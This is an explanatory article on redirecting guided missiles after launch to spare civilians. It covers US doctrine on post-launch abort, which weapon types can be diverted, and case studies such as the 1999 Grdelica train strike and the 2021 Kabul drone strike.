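# Redirecting missiles in flight to spare civilians, and the limits of human reaction time

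## What does it mean to redirect a missile in flight?

A guided munition is a missile or bomb that can correct its path after launch or release. Crews normally use these corrections to hit the target accurately, so that the weapon lands on a vehicle and not in the next street. They can also steer some guided munitions away from the target altogether, and air forces have done this to spare bystanders, meaning civilians near the target whom the attacker did not expect at launch. In these cases, a crew launches at a target it believes is clear of civilians, and a bystander comes into view while the weapon is in the air. If the crew notices soon enough, and if the weapon and the surroundings allow it, the crew can steer the weapon to a place where it should do less harm.

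Redirecting the weapon has to fit into the time to impact, the seconds left before it strikes. A person has to see the bystander, decide and act while the weapon still has enough flight left to go somewhere else.

### One strike, from approval to impact

Schmitt and King give an example in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. A commander approves a strike on an enemy leader, expecting him to be alone in an isolated place. The pilot arrives, scans the area, finds no civilians and releases the weapon. Then video from a drone shows civilians entering the area. Before the weapon lands, the pilot guides it to a spot where he or she thinks it will probably hurt nobody.

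Before the pilot looks at anything, US procedure requires a formal collateral damage estimate for all weapons except guns and small rockets. This is a forecast of the unintended harm to people and property that are not lawful targets. Only a certified analyst may prepare it, and a commander at the level set by the rules of engagement must approve it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the US manual for air attacks on enemies who are close to friendly troops, lists "unknown transients", people who happen to be passing through, among the things the method does not cover. The estimate leaves them out because it describes the place as the planners know it.

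The number of people who have a say at this stage depends on the campaign's rules. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*, Colonel James Beissner, an F-15E pilot, recalls that a ground commander who asked for a bomb used to get one. After a directive tightened the rules, the aircrew and the controller also took part in the decision.

The controller is a joint terminal attack controller, who directs attacking aircraft on behalf of the ground commander and clears them to release weapons. He also has to keep watching the target area for civilians who wander in. Anyone who sees a problem can stop the attack until the weapons are released, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell everyone on the radio net to call an abort whenever they think one is necessary.

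After release, the crew can no longer stop an attack by holding fire. The bombs and short-range missiles that Schmitt and King discuss will come down somewhere within a minute or so. Meanwhile, the information on which the commander based the approval starts to go out of date. Civilians can arrive, as they do in the example, friendly soldiers can appear unexpectedly, or the target can drive off. The crew can also realise that it was never the right target.

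Whether anyone can redirect a weapon after its release depends on the type of weapon. In one worked example in *Close Air Support*, a fighter crew spots a team firing mortars near a base. The controller checks the position, obtains approval and clears the attack, and the crew reports one bomb away with 27 seconds to fly. The bomb is a GBU-38, which steers itself to coordinates by satellite and inertial guidance, and crews typically cannot change the aim of such weapons after release. If a passer-by had walked up to the mortar five seconds into the fall, the crew could have done nothing in the remaining 22 seconds. Crews usually can redirect laser-guided weapons, because these follow a spot of light that a person can move.

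At impact the controller judges whether the attack did what the ground commander wanted. If the crew diverted the weapon on purpose, the enemy leader in the example is presumably alive, and he now knows that someone is trying to kill him. The diverted weapon is lost, but US procedure allows an aircraft to attack the same target again once the controller clears it.

### The names for it

The US Department of Defense calls the general practice post-launch abort. Its dictionary, quoted by Schmitt and King, defines this as "deliberate action taken post-separation to cause a precision munition to miss its target", where separation is when the weapon leaves the aircraft. A bomb that goes astray because a fin jams does not count, because the miss is not deliberate. The definition also excludes ordinary guidance, which may move the point of impact a long way but is meant to hit the target. For example,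 a crew that holds a laser on a moving lorry continuously shifts the impact point to keep the weapon on the lorry.

"Shift cold" is military slang for a post-launch abort that steers the weapon to a place where less harm is expected. According to Schmitt and King, the phrase does not appear in official US doctrine, but the people who conduct air strikes understand it well. The person steering may be a pilot, a weapon systems operator in the back seat, the sensor operator of a drone, or a member of a special forces team on the ground. Crews do it to spare civilians, but also to avoid killing their own side, and sometimes because a strike would breach a government policy that limits civilian casualties more strictly than the law does.

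Schmitt and King name the Israeli Air Force as a user of the practice, along with the United States and its partners in Afghanistan and in the fight against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. More than one country has therefore adopted it, but their account doesn't show how common it is. They give no count of attempts or successes, and they note that the detailed instructions are in special instructions for each theatre and in rules of engagement, both of which are typically classified.

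### Cancelling, diverting and retargeting

People who say that a strike "can be called off" may mean any of three different acts, and the differences matter a great deal to anyone near the target.

Cancelling happens before launch. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the shared list of radio code words for the US services, defines "abort" as ceasing an action or ending an attack before weapons release. In close air support, the controller says the word three times and adds a code letter, if the crew has arranged one, so that an enemy on the frequency cannot fake the call. The weapon stays on the aircraft, and the crew can return in ten minutes if the civilians leave. Cancelling is about the best way to spare civilians, and its only weakness is that it isn't possible after release.

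Diverting happens after launch and sends the weapon to an alternate impact point. Rather awkwardly, the order for it is the same word. Under the procedure that the Joint Chiefs of Staff lay down, a controller who wants a post-launch abort calls the aircraft by name and says "abort", and the crew then steers for a point that it already has. So what the word means after release depends on an agreement that the parties made before release, and the manual goes into some detail about that agreement:

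1. The ground commander authorises the use of a post-launch abort for this attack, and sets requirements both for the alternate impact point and for the ground between it and the target.
2. The controller passes the point to the crew, either as a specific place or as a direction and distance from the target, together with the circumstances in which the crew should use it.
3. The crew reads the instructions back, and says so if it will be unable to comply.
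4. The controller states over the radio that the post-launch abort is approved as briefed.

Under the manual's rule that "silence is not consent", the crew has no authority to divert without that last statement, even if it has received a point.

This is much stricter than the example of the enemy leader, in which the pilot seems to pick the new spot while the weapon is falling. Schmitt and King say that planners with enough time and intelligence may choose alternate points beforehand, but that many attacks are too hurried for this because the target has only just appeared and nobody knows the neighbourhood well. The strictness makes sense in close air support, where friendly soldiers are nearby by definition and a pilot who improvises could easily hit them. But it also means that a crew may have a redirectable weapon, a clear view of a bystander and several seconds to act, and still lack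 permission to redirect the weapon.

Retargeting means sending a weapon in flight against a new enemy target. It differs from a post-launch abort because its purpose is to hit someone, though it also makes the weapon miss its original target and so could be read as fitting the dictionary definition of an abort. The manual gives controllers five questions for deciding whether an attack is proportionate. Is the target positively identified as a lawful one? Which civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method spare them and still do the job? If not, how many people will the attack probably hurt? Is that harm excessive for what the attack should gain? A crew that diverts a weapon towards empty ground has to ask what it will do there, and whether the original target was worth the harm that has just become likely. A crew that retargets has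 to answer all five questions again in the same few seconds, about people it may have been watching for even less time. Evidence that crews can divert a weapon safely is therefore weak evidence that they could retarget one safely.

### A procedure of last resort

US doctrine discourages redirecting missiles in flight, despite the idea's appeal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the ability of some guided weapons to shift their impact point as "very limited" and call the post-launch abort a procedure of last resort. They want crews to consider it only in rare cases and to be careful about using it in urban areas. They also say, in a sentence that Schmitt and King single out, that nobody should present the tactic to decision makers as "a viable option" for limiting collateral damage.

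Weapons in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds, and a weapon near the end of its flight can no longer turn far, so the decision has to come very early. Any hesitation by the crew reduces how far the impact point can move. A printed warning in the procedure states that moving the impact away from the target may significantly increase the risk to civilians or friendly troops. The planners studied the target but may have barely looked at the land next to it.

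These quotations come from the 2014 edition, which added the passage on post-launch abort, according to its list of changes from the 2009 edition. A newer edition came out in 2019, and Brady (2021), in *Less Is More*, describes it as the most current as of 2021. A March 2025 chart by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) marks current joint publications as available online only to holders of a military access card. The quotations are therefore sound evidence of US doctrine in 2014, but not of the text in force today.

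The passage also seems to contradict itself. It forbids briefing the abort to decision makers as a way to reduce civilian harm, yet it requires a commander to approve an abort plan in advance and lists the unknown passer-by as a danger that such a plan can mitigate. The likeliest reading is that the two rules govern different decisions. The commander should give the abort no weight when deciding whether to strike, but once the strike is approved, it is sensible to have an alternate impact point ready in case the situation on the ground changes. The manual does not say this explicitly, but the passage is hard to make sense of otherwise.

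On that reading the rule is sound, for reasons beyond the physics. If planners already expect people to walk past the target, they have better remedies than a post-launch abort: a smaller warhead, a delayed fuze that confines the fragments, an aim point off to one side, an approach that carries a stray weapon away from the nearest houses, or a different hour. None of these depends on anyone noticing something during the flight. An abort works only if someone sees the bystander on the screen and recognises a civilian, someone with authority decides to divert, the crew steers in time, and the alternate impact point is empty. If each of those five steps had a success rate of nine in ten, a figure invented for illustration, and the steps were independent, an abort planned as a safeguard would succeed 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent.

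The worse problem is that a commander who believes the crew can always divert the weapon may approve a strike beside a busy road that he would otherwise have refused. More bystanders would then walk into the path of weapons in flight, and crews would have to attempt more aborts. Some of those would fail, so the safeguard could increase civilian deaths. No figures show that this has happened, but the incentive is clear enough to justify leaving the possibility of an abort out of the decision to strike.

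The manual deals with close air support, and its pessimism about aborting may not apply to a drone crew that has watched an isolated compound for hours and fires from far enough away to have a minute of flight time. Schmitt and King repeat the manual's caution but still regard the shift cold as a welcome development for civilians and armed forces alike. However, better odds of an abort do not add the bystander to the damage estimate. The drone crew, too, should launch only if the strike would be acceptable with a weapon that could not be redirected, and should still have the alternate impact point ready.

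## Which weapons can be turned away after launch, and how?

To divert a weapon after launch, a crew needs a way to send it new instructions in flight and a picture of the target clear enough to show a bystander. Some weapons come with both, and some with only the first. Guidance alone does not let a crew divert a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short briefing for the US Congress, lists parts that let a guided munition correct its path, including inertial units that measure its motion, satellite navigation receivers, laser seekers and radar seekers.

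### Moving the laser spot

The operator of a laser-guided weapon watches live video of the target while someone keeps a laser pointed at it. The weapon's seeker follows the laser spot, so moving the spot moves the point of impact, as far as the weapon can still turn.

In an article that FlaglerLive republished in 2021, Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, describes sitting with a British drone crew in Nevada during a strike in Syria. Their Hellfire missile, fired from a drone at 20,000 feet, hit an Islamic State fighter on a motorcycle. The crew had to keep the laser on him as he rode. In a shift cold, a crew uses the same control to move the laser spot off the target.

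The Hellfire is the only weapon that the Joint Chiefs of Staff name as capable of a post-launch abort. Schmitt and King, in Just Security, also include laser-guided rockets and several laser-guided bombs, among them the Paveway II and the GBU-54. The Joint Chiefs' manual describes attempting an abort with those two bombs as "not recommended". Both accounts can be right, because an abort may be possible but unwise. The manual gives no reason, but Schmitt and King supply a likely one. A missile is generally more agile than a bomb, which has only gravity and a tail kit to steer it, so a missile can land farther away in less time. A 2,000-pound Paveway III must also land much farther from bystanders to spare them, because its blast radius is much larger than that of a Hellfire, whose warhead often weighs under 20 pounds.

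Another aircraft or a soldier on the ground may aim the laser instead of the crew that launches the weapon, an arrangement called a "buddy-lase". If the pilot who launched the weapon then notices a child on the video, he cannot move the laser spot himself. He has to reach the person with the laser by radio, and that person has to understand where to move it.

Cloud is the main reason crews lose the chance to intervene. Even light cloud can disrupt the beam, according to Lee, and it can also hide the target from the camera. The crew still needs a clear beam after deciding to divert, because the weapon has to follow the spot to the alternate impact point.

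### Steering through the missile's own camera

Some missiles carry a camera in the nose and send video back to the operator. The Spike NLOS, made by the Israeli arms company Rafael, weighs about 70 kilograms and can hit targets up to 32 kilometres from a ground launcher, beyond the operator's sight. According to Army Technology's *Spike NLOS non line of sight missile system*, its seeker sends live video over an encrypted two-way radio link, which keeps a person in control throughout the flight.

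Lockheed Martin, which offers the Spike NLOS missile to American customers, advertises in *Spike NLOS* that operators can "alter or abort the mission" on the way to the target. EuroSpike adds on its European sales page, also titled *Spike NLOS*, that they can adjust the path or assign a new target. These are the companies' own claims, and neither company explains where an aborted missile comes down, which matters to anyone living under its path.

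As a missile approaches its target, the picture from its nose camera becomes more detailed but covers less ground. A view 5 degrees wide, to take an illustrative figure, would cover a strip about 440 metres across from 5 kilometres away, and about 44 metres across from 500 metres. By the time the operator can make out what a person is carrying, someone else running in from the side may still be outside the frame.

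Fibre-optic missiles work in much the same way, but the picture and the commands travel along a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the missile. Jacobs (1989), in *The Fiberoptic Guided Missile (FOG-M)*, described a US Army demonstrator with a television camera in its nose. Its gunner sat in a hidden vehicle and chose the target on a screen. Rafael's Spike LR2 is a current example, with a range of up to 5.5 kilometres. Army Recognition's *Denmark completes first Spike LR2 missile live firing from Eagle V armored* reported in 2026 that Denmark had fired it from an armoured vehicle.

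EuroSpike's *Spike LR2* offers a "fire and observe" mode, in which the gunner can correct the missile's course, pick a new target or abort. But EuroSpike's wording is loose, because its description of the abort capability mentions only changing targets, which does not by itself spare anyone.

An enemy cannot easily jam the fibre, as officials of Polyphem, another fibre-optic missile project, told AFCEA, an association for military communications. But the fibre limits the missile's range. *Spike ER2*, published by the maker, EuroSpike, lists that larger missile's range as 10 kilometres on fibre and 16 on a radio link. If the fibre breaks, the gunner loses both the picture and the controls.

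### Cruise missiles and glide bombs with two-way links

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile, in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead, that ships and submarines fire at targets on land. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, the official description by the US Navy's air systems command, states that controllers can redirect the Block IV version by satellite, either to one of 15 alternate targets stored before launch or to any other coordinates. Those coordinates could presumably be in empty desert. The newer Block V can also take updates in flight.

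The US Navy and Raytheon, which makes the Tomahawk, have demonstrated that the missile can be redirected in flight. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*, based on the company's announcement, describes a test in which a missile photographed the ground below, sent the image to fleet headquarters and circled until new orders came. SpaceDaily's *Tomahawk demos new capabilities* reports that the orders came from Bahrain while the missile was off California. The missile then hit the new aim point. *Modern, mature, powerful*, published by Raytheon's parent company, RTX, claims that the missile can circle for hours, which may well be right, and change course "instantly on command", which is impossible for a missile weighing a tonne and a half.

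The controllers in that test saw a photograph. NAVAIR mentions the camera only as a way to report damage after a strike, and nothing in these accounts suggests continuous video of the target. Tomahawk controllers have far more time than a Hellfire crew but a much worse view, so they would probably need a drone or a person watching the target to learn that a bus has stopped beside it.

A loitering munition, usually a small drone with a warhead, also circles until its operator sends it at a target. If the design lets the operator break off the attack, the weapon can climb away and circle again. This is an advantage over every other method here, because the operator can wait for the bystander to leave instead of immediately finding another place for the weapon to hit. The weapon still has to come down somewhere when its fuel or battery runs out. NAVAIR says the Tomahawk missile can also loiter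 before an attack, but does not claim that it can pull out of a final dive.

The important new weapon for fighter crews is the GBU-53/B StormBreaker, a 250-pound glide bomb with folding wings and an encrypted radio link that lets a crew or a ground controller track the bomb, update its target, choose another target or order an abort. The evidence is better than marketing material because it comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of new weapons. According to its fiscal 2020 report, *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, F-15E fighters released 59 of the bombs in operational tests, and those flights demonstrated a commanded abort. The public report does not give how many aborts the crews tried or how late in the flight an abort still worked.

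DOT&E describes the link as a way to track and command the bomb, and does not mention video from the bomb's seeker. The crew therefore has to rely on the aircraft's own sensors, which may be far from the target, or on someone closer to it.

### Weapons that nobody can divert

The GBU-38 in the mortar example is a plain JDAM (Joint Direct Attack Munition), an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit in its tail. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*, the aircrew can change the stored coordinates by hand until release. The Air Force lists in-flight updates only as a feature being tested for possible future use.

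Most ballistic missiles cannot be recalled either, but for a different reason. The engine burns only during the first part of the flight, and then the missile coasts like a thrown stone on a path already set by its speed and direction. Some newer types can steer in the final phase, but that does not in itself mean operators have a communication link to change the target.

Missiles that soldiers call "fire and forget" follow their own seeker after launch. The gunner locks the seeker on to a tank, fires, and is free to take cover. EuroSpike also sells the fibre-optic Spike LR2 with a fire-and-forget mode, in which it engages the target autonomously, so whether the gunner can divert it depends on the mode he chose before firing. He has good reason to choose fire-and-forget, since staying to watch the screen makes him easier to find and shoot. An army could therefore fire most of its Spike LR2s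 with no way to abort them, even though the missile has an abort function.

### How much had changed by 2026?

Schmitt and King wrote in 2017 that the weapons crews could redirect were primarily laser-guided. That was fair for the air strikes they were discussing, in which a crew attacks a person or vehicle that has only just appeared. It was a little narrow as a description of all redirectable weapons, since the Tomahawk Block IV, which can be redirected without laser guidance, had been in service since 2004.

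The F-15E reached initial operational capability with the StormBreaker bomb in 2022, and the Navy put the bomb on its F/A-18s in late 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. The magazine reported in March 2026 that US fighters had used it against Houthi sites in Yemen in 2025 and, citing Navy data, that it can be aborted after release. It does not mention anyone aborting a strike there. Smaller weapons are getting radio links too. FORCE's *RAFAEL Unveils the AEROSPIKE Missile* describes an air-launched missile for close air support with a link that, according to its maker, allows retargeting and abort.

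Two-way links have made it possible to redirect many more types of weapon, but most bombs probably still can't be redirected after release. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested money for up to 806 StormBreakers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-53 StormBreaker (Small Diameter Bomb II)*. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet projects a total inventory of 217,746 JDAM tail kits, at about $22,000 each in 2007 dollars. Forces have used up many of those and fitted some with laser seekers, but bombs that nobody can divert probably still far outnumber StormBreakers.

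### What defeats an abort

Cloud obstructs newer weapons less than it obstructs a laser, but this helps attackers more than bystanders. The StormBreaker's seeker includes a radar so that the weapon can hit moving vehicles in bad weather. A crew above the cloud can therefore attack a lorry that the aircraft's cameras cannot see. The crew could also send an abort command through the cloud, but would have no picture showing that it was needed.

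Even in clear air, the video may be too poor. Schmitt and King require live video sharp enough to reveal civilians, and warn that limited bandwidth can make this difficult. A data link also cannot help bystanders whom nobody can see. Lee points out that even a sharp overhead camera cannot show people behind walls, under trees or in tunnels.

Jamming threatens radio links in particular. EuroSpike, which sells the Spike NLOS, calls the missile's frequencies "immune to jamming", a strong claim for any radio and one that only the seller makes. Jamming of satellite navigation is a separate problem. With a good satellite signal, half of all JDAMs should land within 5 metres of the aim point. Without one, the U.S. Air Force promises only 30 metres. A similar loss of accuracy in a weapon that a crew can divert would matter a good deal if the alternate impact point were a small yard between houses.

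Problems with the link often arise without enemy interference. In the 2020 tests of the StormBreaker, DOT&E found that loading the link's secret keys was cumbersome and that crews could not verify them before mission time. Controllers on the ground used several different radio kits, did not know them all well, and as a result passed incorrect target data to the weapon. Wrong data is arguably worse than no data, because it could divert the bomb onto the people it was meant to spare.

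The trouble lasted for years. The Navy flew four StormBreaker missions in fiscal 2021 and all four failed, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II*. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*, records seven unsuccessful attempts to complete two remaining tests. Weather prevented three, the Navy canceled two because of wrong keys, and a jammed bomb rack stopped another. The last failed because of a combination of a faulty weapon, weather and incompatible radio networks on two aircraft. These tests covered whole attacks under strict range rules, so they don't show how often aborts would fail in combat. They do show that many things, including keys and radio networks, have to match before a command can get through. DOT&E also reports that by 2024 squadrons were consistently loading the right keys.

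A failed data link is easy to overlook. A laser-guided weapon relies on the same laser spot for the attack and the abort, so a crew that loses the laser knows at once that something is wrong. A bomb with its own navigation and seeker may still hit a stationary target after its link has failed, so the strike looks like a success and the crew discovers the fault only when it tries to abort a later one. Crews that want to rely on an abort should therefore check the link before release and assume they cannot divert a weapon that does not respond.

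| Family and example | Means of diversion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided weapon (Hellfire) | Move the laser spot | Cloud; bombs turn less far than missiles |
| Camera and radio link (Spike NLOS) | Steer or abort by live video | Jamming; narrow view near the target |
| Camera and optical fibre (Spike LR2) | Steer or abort through the fibre | Length of the fibre |
| Linked cruise missile (Tomahawk Block IV) | Send new coordinates by satellite | Someone else must watch the target |
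| Linked glide bomb (StormBreaker) | Order an abort or a new target by radio | Wrong keys or mismatched networks |
| Loitering munition (small armed drones; Tomahawk can also loiter) | Break off and circle, if the design allows | Link; fuel or battery |
| Bomb with stored coordinates (JDAM) | None | No link |
| Ballistic missile (most types) | None | Path settled early in flight |
| Fire-and-forget missile (Spike LR2 in that mode) | None | Follows its own seeker |

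## What has happened when civilians appeared after launch?

The best-documented case occurred on 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, when a US F-15E fighter attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. It used the AGM-130, a heavy glide bomb with a rocket motor and a nose camera. Satellite navigation takes the bomb towards the target, and a crew member then steers it using live video from the camera. While the bomb was in the air, a passenger train from Belgrade ran on to the bridge, and the bomb cut the train's second carriage in half. The aircraft came round again and released another AGM-130, which also hit the train.

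Nobody has established how many people died. A committee that reviewed the air campaign for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reported at least ten dead and 15 injured. Human Rights Watch (2000) put the number of dead at 20. The Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica*, a notice about a memorial ceremony, gives 15 identified victims and an assumed death toll of more than 50 passengers.

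### "Less than a second to go"

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, explained the strike at a press conference the next day. He said the pilot had launched from many miles away and was staring at his aim point on a screen about five inches across. With "less than a second to go", the pilot caught a flash of movement, which was the train. By then, according to Clark, the bomb was locked on and the pilot could not dump it. He then played video of the attack, in which the train moves onto the bridge so fast that the accident looks unavoidable.

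The video ran at about three times normal speed, as the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau reported in January 2000 and a Pentagon spokesman confirmed. *Tape of NATO strike on train shown at three times normal* (2000), a news report from the same week, gives the official explanation. Analysts at NATO's air operations centre in Vicenza routinely watched such footage at double speed, and nobody reset the speed before the file went to military headquarters in Belgium. The transfer also lost the timing data. Software then compressed the video again for the internet by dropping frames that looked alike, which made it jerky and may have increased the speed from double to triple.

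That is a believable accident, but the response to it is harder to excuse. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reports that NATO found the mistake in October 1999 but kept the fast version on its website, and that the US Air Force saw "no reason" to make the error public.

### Does the claim survive the corrected film?

The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet that relayed the Rundschau's findings, reports 2.3 seconds of film between the train's appearance and the impact. Tripling that to correct for the sped-up video gives 6.9 seconds, the figure in *Keine Fragen mehr* (2000), an article in the German weekly Jungle World. The train's speed supports the correction. In the video as NATO showed it, the train would be travelling at about 300 kilometres an hour, faster than a German high-speed express. With the video slowed to a third of that speed, the train would be travelling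 at a plausible 100 kilometres an hour.

The Rundschau later raised the factor from three to 4.7. If the 2.3 seconds are right, this would give the crew almost 11 seconds and put the train's speed at about 64 kilometres an hour, which is also plausible in a gorge. No single factor can be exact, because the timing data are lost and some frames are missing. The ICTY committee used a technical study by a German, Ekkehard Wenz, and judged that even by his estimate the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

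Clark's claim is wrong as a statement of how long the train was visible, since even the sped-up film shows it for more than two seconds. But Clark was describing when the pilot noticed the train, based on what he had heard from the team at the Aviano air base in Italy that carried out the mission. The film can't show when the pilot noticed it. If the crew's account is accurate, the train was on the screen for about seven seconds and they missed it for about six of them.

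In the account Clark presented for NATO, the crew had no time to react, but the corrected film suggests that they had some time and used almost all of it before seeing the train. Human Rights Watch likewise says that the pilot "failed to observe the approaching train". Why a trained person can miss a train on a screen is a question for research on attention, and the answer matters for the remedy. A faster physical response would not have helped this crew, but another person watching the screen might have.

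### Could the crew have moved the bomb?

After the correction, officials still said that diversion had been impossible. The Pentagon spokesman P.J. Crowley told CBS News that the crew could not divert the missile "before the train came into their field of vision". No crew can divert a missile to spare people they have not yet seen, so the dispute is about the seconds after the train appeared. Officials said diversion was impossible then too, but gave no figure for how far the missile could still turn.

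Clark's remark that the bomb was locked does not settle the matter either. A locked seeker holds the chosen aim point without further help, but at least one infrared seeker designed for the AGM-130 let the weapons officer shift a locked aim point slightly and lock on again. The ICTY committee noticed in the film that the aim point dropped a couple of feet in the last few seconds before impact. If the crew moved it to hit the bridge more accurately, they still had control of the bomb at that stage, but the movement is not evidence of control if the seeker simply drifted.

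Shifting the impact point by a couple of feet would not have saved anyone, because a bomb of this size has to land a long way from a train to spare the passengers. It isn't clear that an AGM-130 could divert that far with seven seconds left, let alone with the four or five remaining after a person had recognised the train and decided to act.

The train's stopping distance was a further problem, which neither NATO nor its critics stressed. At 100 kilometres an hour the train covered about 190 metres in 6.9 seconds, and a passenger train at that speed needs several hundred metres to stop. Had the bomb struck the bridge a few seconds earlier, the train would probably have run into the gap. The passengers were therefore in danger well before they came into the camera's view. Somebody needed to watch the railway line, because watching the nose camera more carefully could only have revealed the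 danger late.

Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) made that criticism in other terms, arguing that the attacking aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area to check for trains and then waited for this one to cross. An overflight would have exposed a crew to Yugoslav air defences. The ICTY committee found nothing unlawful in flying above the reach of those defences, but added that commanders still had to take practicable measures to distinguish civilians from military targets. Checking the railway line for trains before a midday attack on its bridge seems a fairly modest such measure.

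### What the tribunal's committee decided

The committee considered the bridge a legitimate military objective and found, contrary to what Wenz had argued, that the crew had not deliberately targeted the train with the first bomb. It observed that in the frames Wenz used, the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only after the bomb was in flight. In its opinion, the person guiding the bomb failed to recognise the train's arrival "over a very short period of time", and this failure was not a sufficient basis for an investigation.

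Wenz also suggested that the aircraft was an F-15E, which carries a pilot and a weapon systems officer, and that the officer was guiding the bomb. The ICTY committee called this irrelevant because either person would have been doing several things at once, including keeping the aircraft in the air. That reasoning is weak, because keeping the aircraft in the air is the pilot's job. As Amnesty International pointed out, the weapons officer in an F-15E controls the bombs, so he could give the picture in front of him much more attention than a lone pilot could. He may still have had threats to watch for. The committee could have asked him, but CBS News reported that it did not interview those who had directed or carried out the bombing. By its own account, the committee relied exclusively on documents, and heavily on NATO's press statements. It described the weapons as laser-guided one paragraph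 before quoting a US official who called them electro-optically guided, which means guided by a camera picture.

The committee had to decide whether there was credible evidence tending to show a crime within the tribunal's jurisdiction. A crew can make an avoidable mistake without committing a crime, and the committee did not find that the crew could have done nothing, though people sometimes cite its report as proof of that.

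### The second bomb

The crew's second bomb is much harder to defend, because lack of time does not explain it. Clark said the pilot realised he had hit the train and not the bridge, believed he still had to accomplish his mission, and circled back. He aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the one where the train had arrived. Smoke and cloud then hid the bridge, the train had slid forward, and the bomb hit it again. Clark called this "an uncanny accident".

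The dimensions of the bridge and train make it somewhat less uncanny. The ICTY committee cites an estimate that the bridge was 50 metres long, and the train had five carriages. If each carriage was about 25 metres long, a typical figure, the train was more than twice as long as the bridge. Any aim point on such a short bridge would be close to a train that had just stopped on it.

Amnesty International concluded that the crew should have stopped the attack, and that continuing appeared to violate the duty to cancel or suspend an attack in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It added that if the pilot understood his orders as destroying the bridge regardless of the harm to civilians, that would also violate the rules of distinction and proportionality. NATO had not argued that the bridge was important enough at that moment to justify the deaths. The ICTY committee was divided over whether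 the crew had shown an element of recklessness with this bomb, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

The crew knew about the train before releasing the second bomb, and they had minutes to decide not to release it. Whatever one thinks of the seven seconds before the first impact, preventing the second would not have required faster reactions or better steering of the weapon.

### A motorcyclist in Syria, 2018

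Anyone could watch the few seconds of film disputed in the Grdelica case, but the public has only a sentence or two about a British strike in eastern Syria on 26 March 2018. A Royal Air Force Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a vehicle carrying Islamic State fighters. According to BBC News' *Syria war*, the Ministry of Defence said that a civilian on a motorbike crossed the target area "at the last minute" and that the missile killed him unintentionally.

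The phrase doesn't specify how many seconds before impact the motorcyclist came into view. If it was 15, the crew may have missed a real chance to divert the missile, but if it was two, they had no chance. Either is possible. A motorcycle at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so its rider could easily have been outside a close-up picture of the vehicle when the missile left the drone.

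The ministry also did not say whether anyone saw him before the explosion. Its first statement reported only that the missile had successfully destroyed the vehicle and its occupants. The defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, later told Parliament that "routine and detailed post-strike analysis" had shown that a civilian had died. The crew may have seen the motorcyclist at once and reported him, or the analysts may have found him later in the recording. In the second case, the strike would resemble Grdelica, because the bystander was on the screen but nobody noticed him in time.

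### The car in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car. The operators mistakenly believed the car was about to be used against the airport, where an attack three days earlier had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. They also failed to spot a child, the error that accounts of the strike often focus on. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

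The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, the public summary of a classified inquiry, found that neither the car nor its driver posed a risk to US forces. The operators had followed the car for eight hours and misread what they saw. The assessment of who was in the target area was also wrong. The summary attributes the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the habit of fitting new observations to what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. Investigators questioned 29 people under oath and found no violation of law.

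The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, told reporters that the video showed a child in the area two minutes before launch, though he said the child was easy to miss in real time. CNN had reported in September 2021 that the CIA warned, seconds before impact, that civilians were probably there. An operator who recognised the child two minutes before launch could have cancelled the strike without redirecting anything, so human reaction time does not explain the failure to cancel it. The CIA's warning would have had to reach the crew within seconds, and the crew would then have had to find a harmless place for the missile in a crowded residential district. Human reaction time may well have made that impossible.

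A successful abort could have spared the ten people in that courtyard, but the operators would still have believed that the driver was a bomber. They would have kept following an innocent man, and might have fired again once he had driven away from the children. Had they noticed the child, they would also have weighed that child's life against an attack on the airport that the driver was not planning. An abort can correct a mistake about who has walked into the area, provided that someone sees the newcomer, but it does not correct a mistake about the target.

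NATO made a similar error two days after the Grdelica strike. Its pilots attacked a convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo that they believed was military, and killed some 70 to 75 civilians. The ICTY committee's timeline shows how long a chain of command can take to act on a doubt. At about 12.40, someone remarked that Serbian forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. The order to suspend the attacks until the target could be verified came at around 13.00. The committee credited the crews with stopping as soon as they became aware of civilians, which may be fair, but the 20 minutes between the remark and the order was longer than any bomb's flight.

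### A missile diverted over Gaza, 2014

In July 2014, during their campaign in Gaza, Israeli forces published a video that seems to show a missile being successfully diverted. *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact After They See Civilians Entering*, an article in the conservative American outlet TheBlaze, describes the sequence. Soldiers are following a suspected militant who has just left a building. They launch, and a 30-second countdown begins. With 20 seconds left, one of them says the man may have gone back inside and they may have to abort. Another can no longer see him and agrees.

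The crew decides to wait until the last second and then let the missile explode in an open area. A soldier shouts that there are people there. The crew steers the missile again, and seconds later it explodes on open ground.

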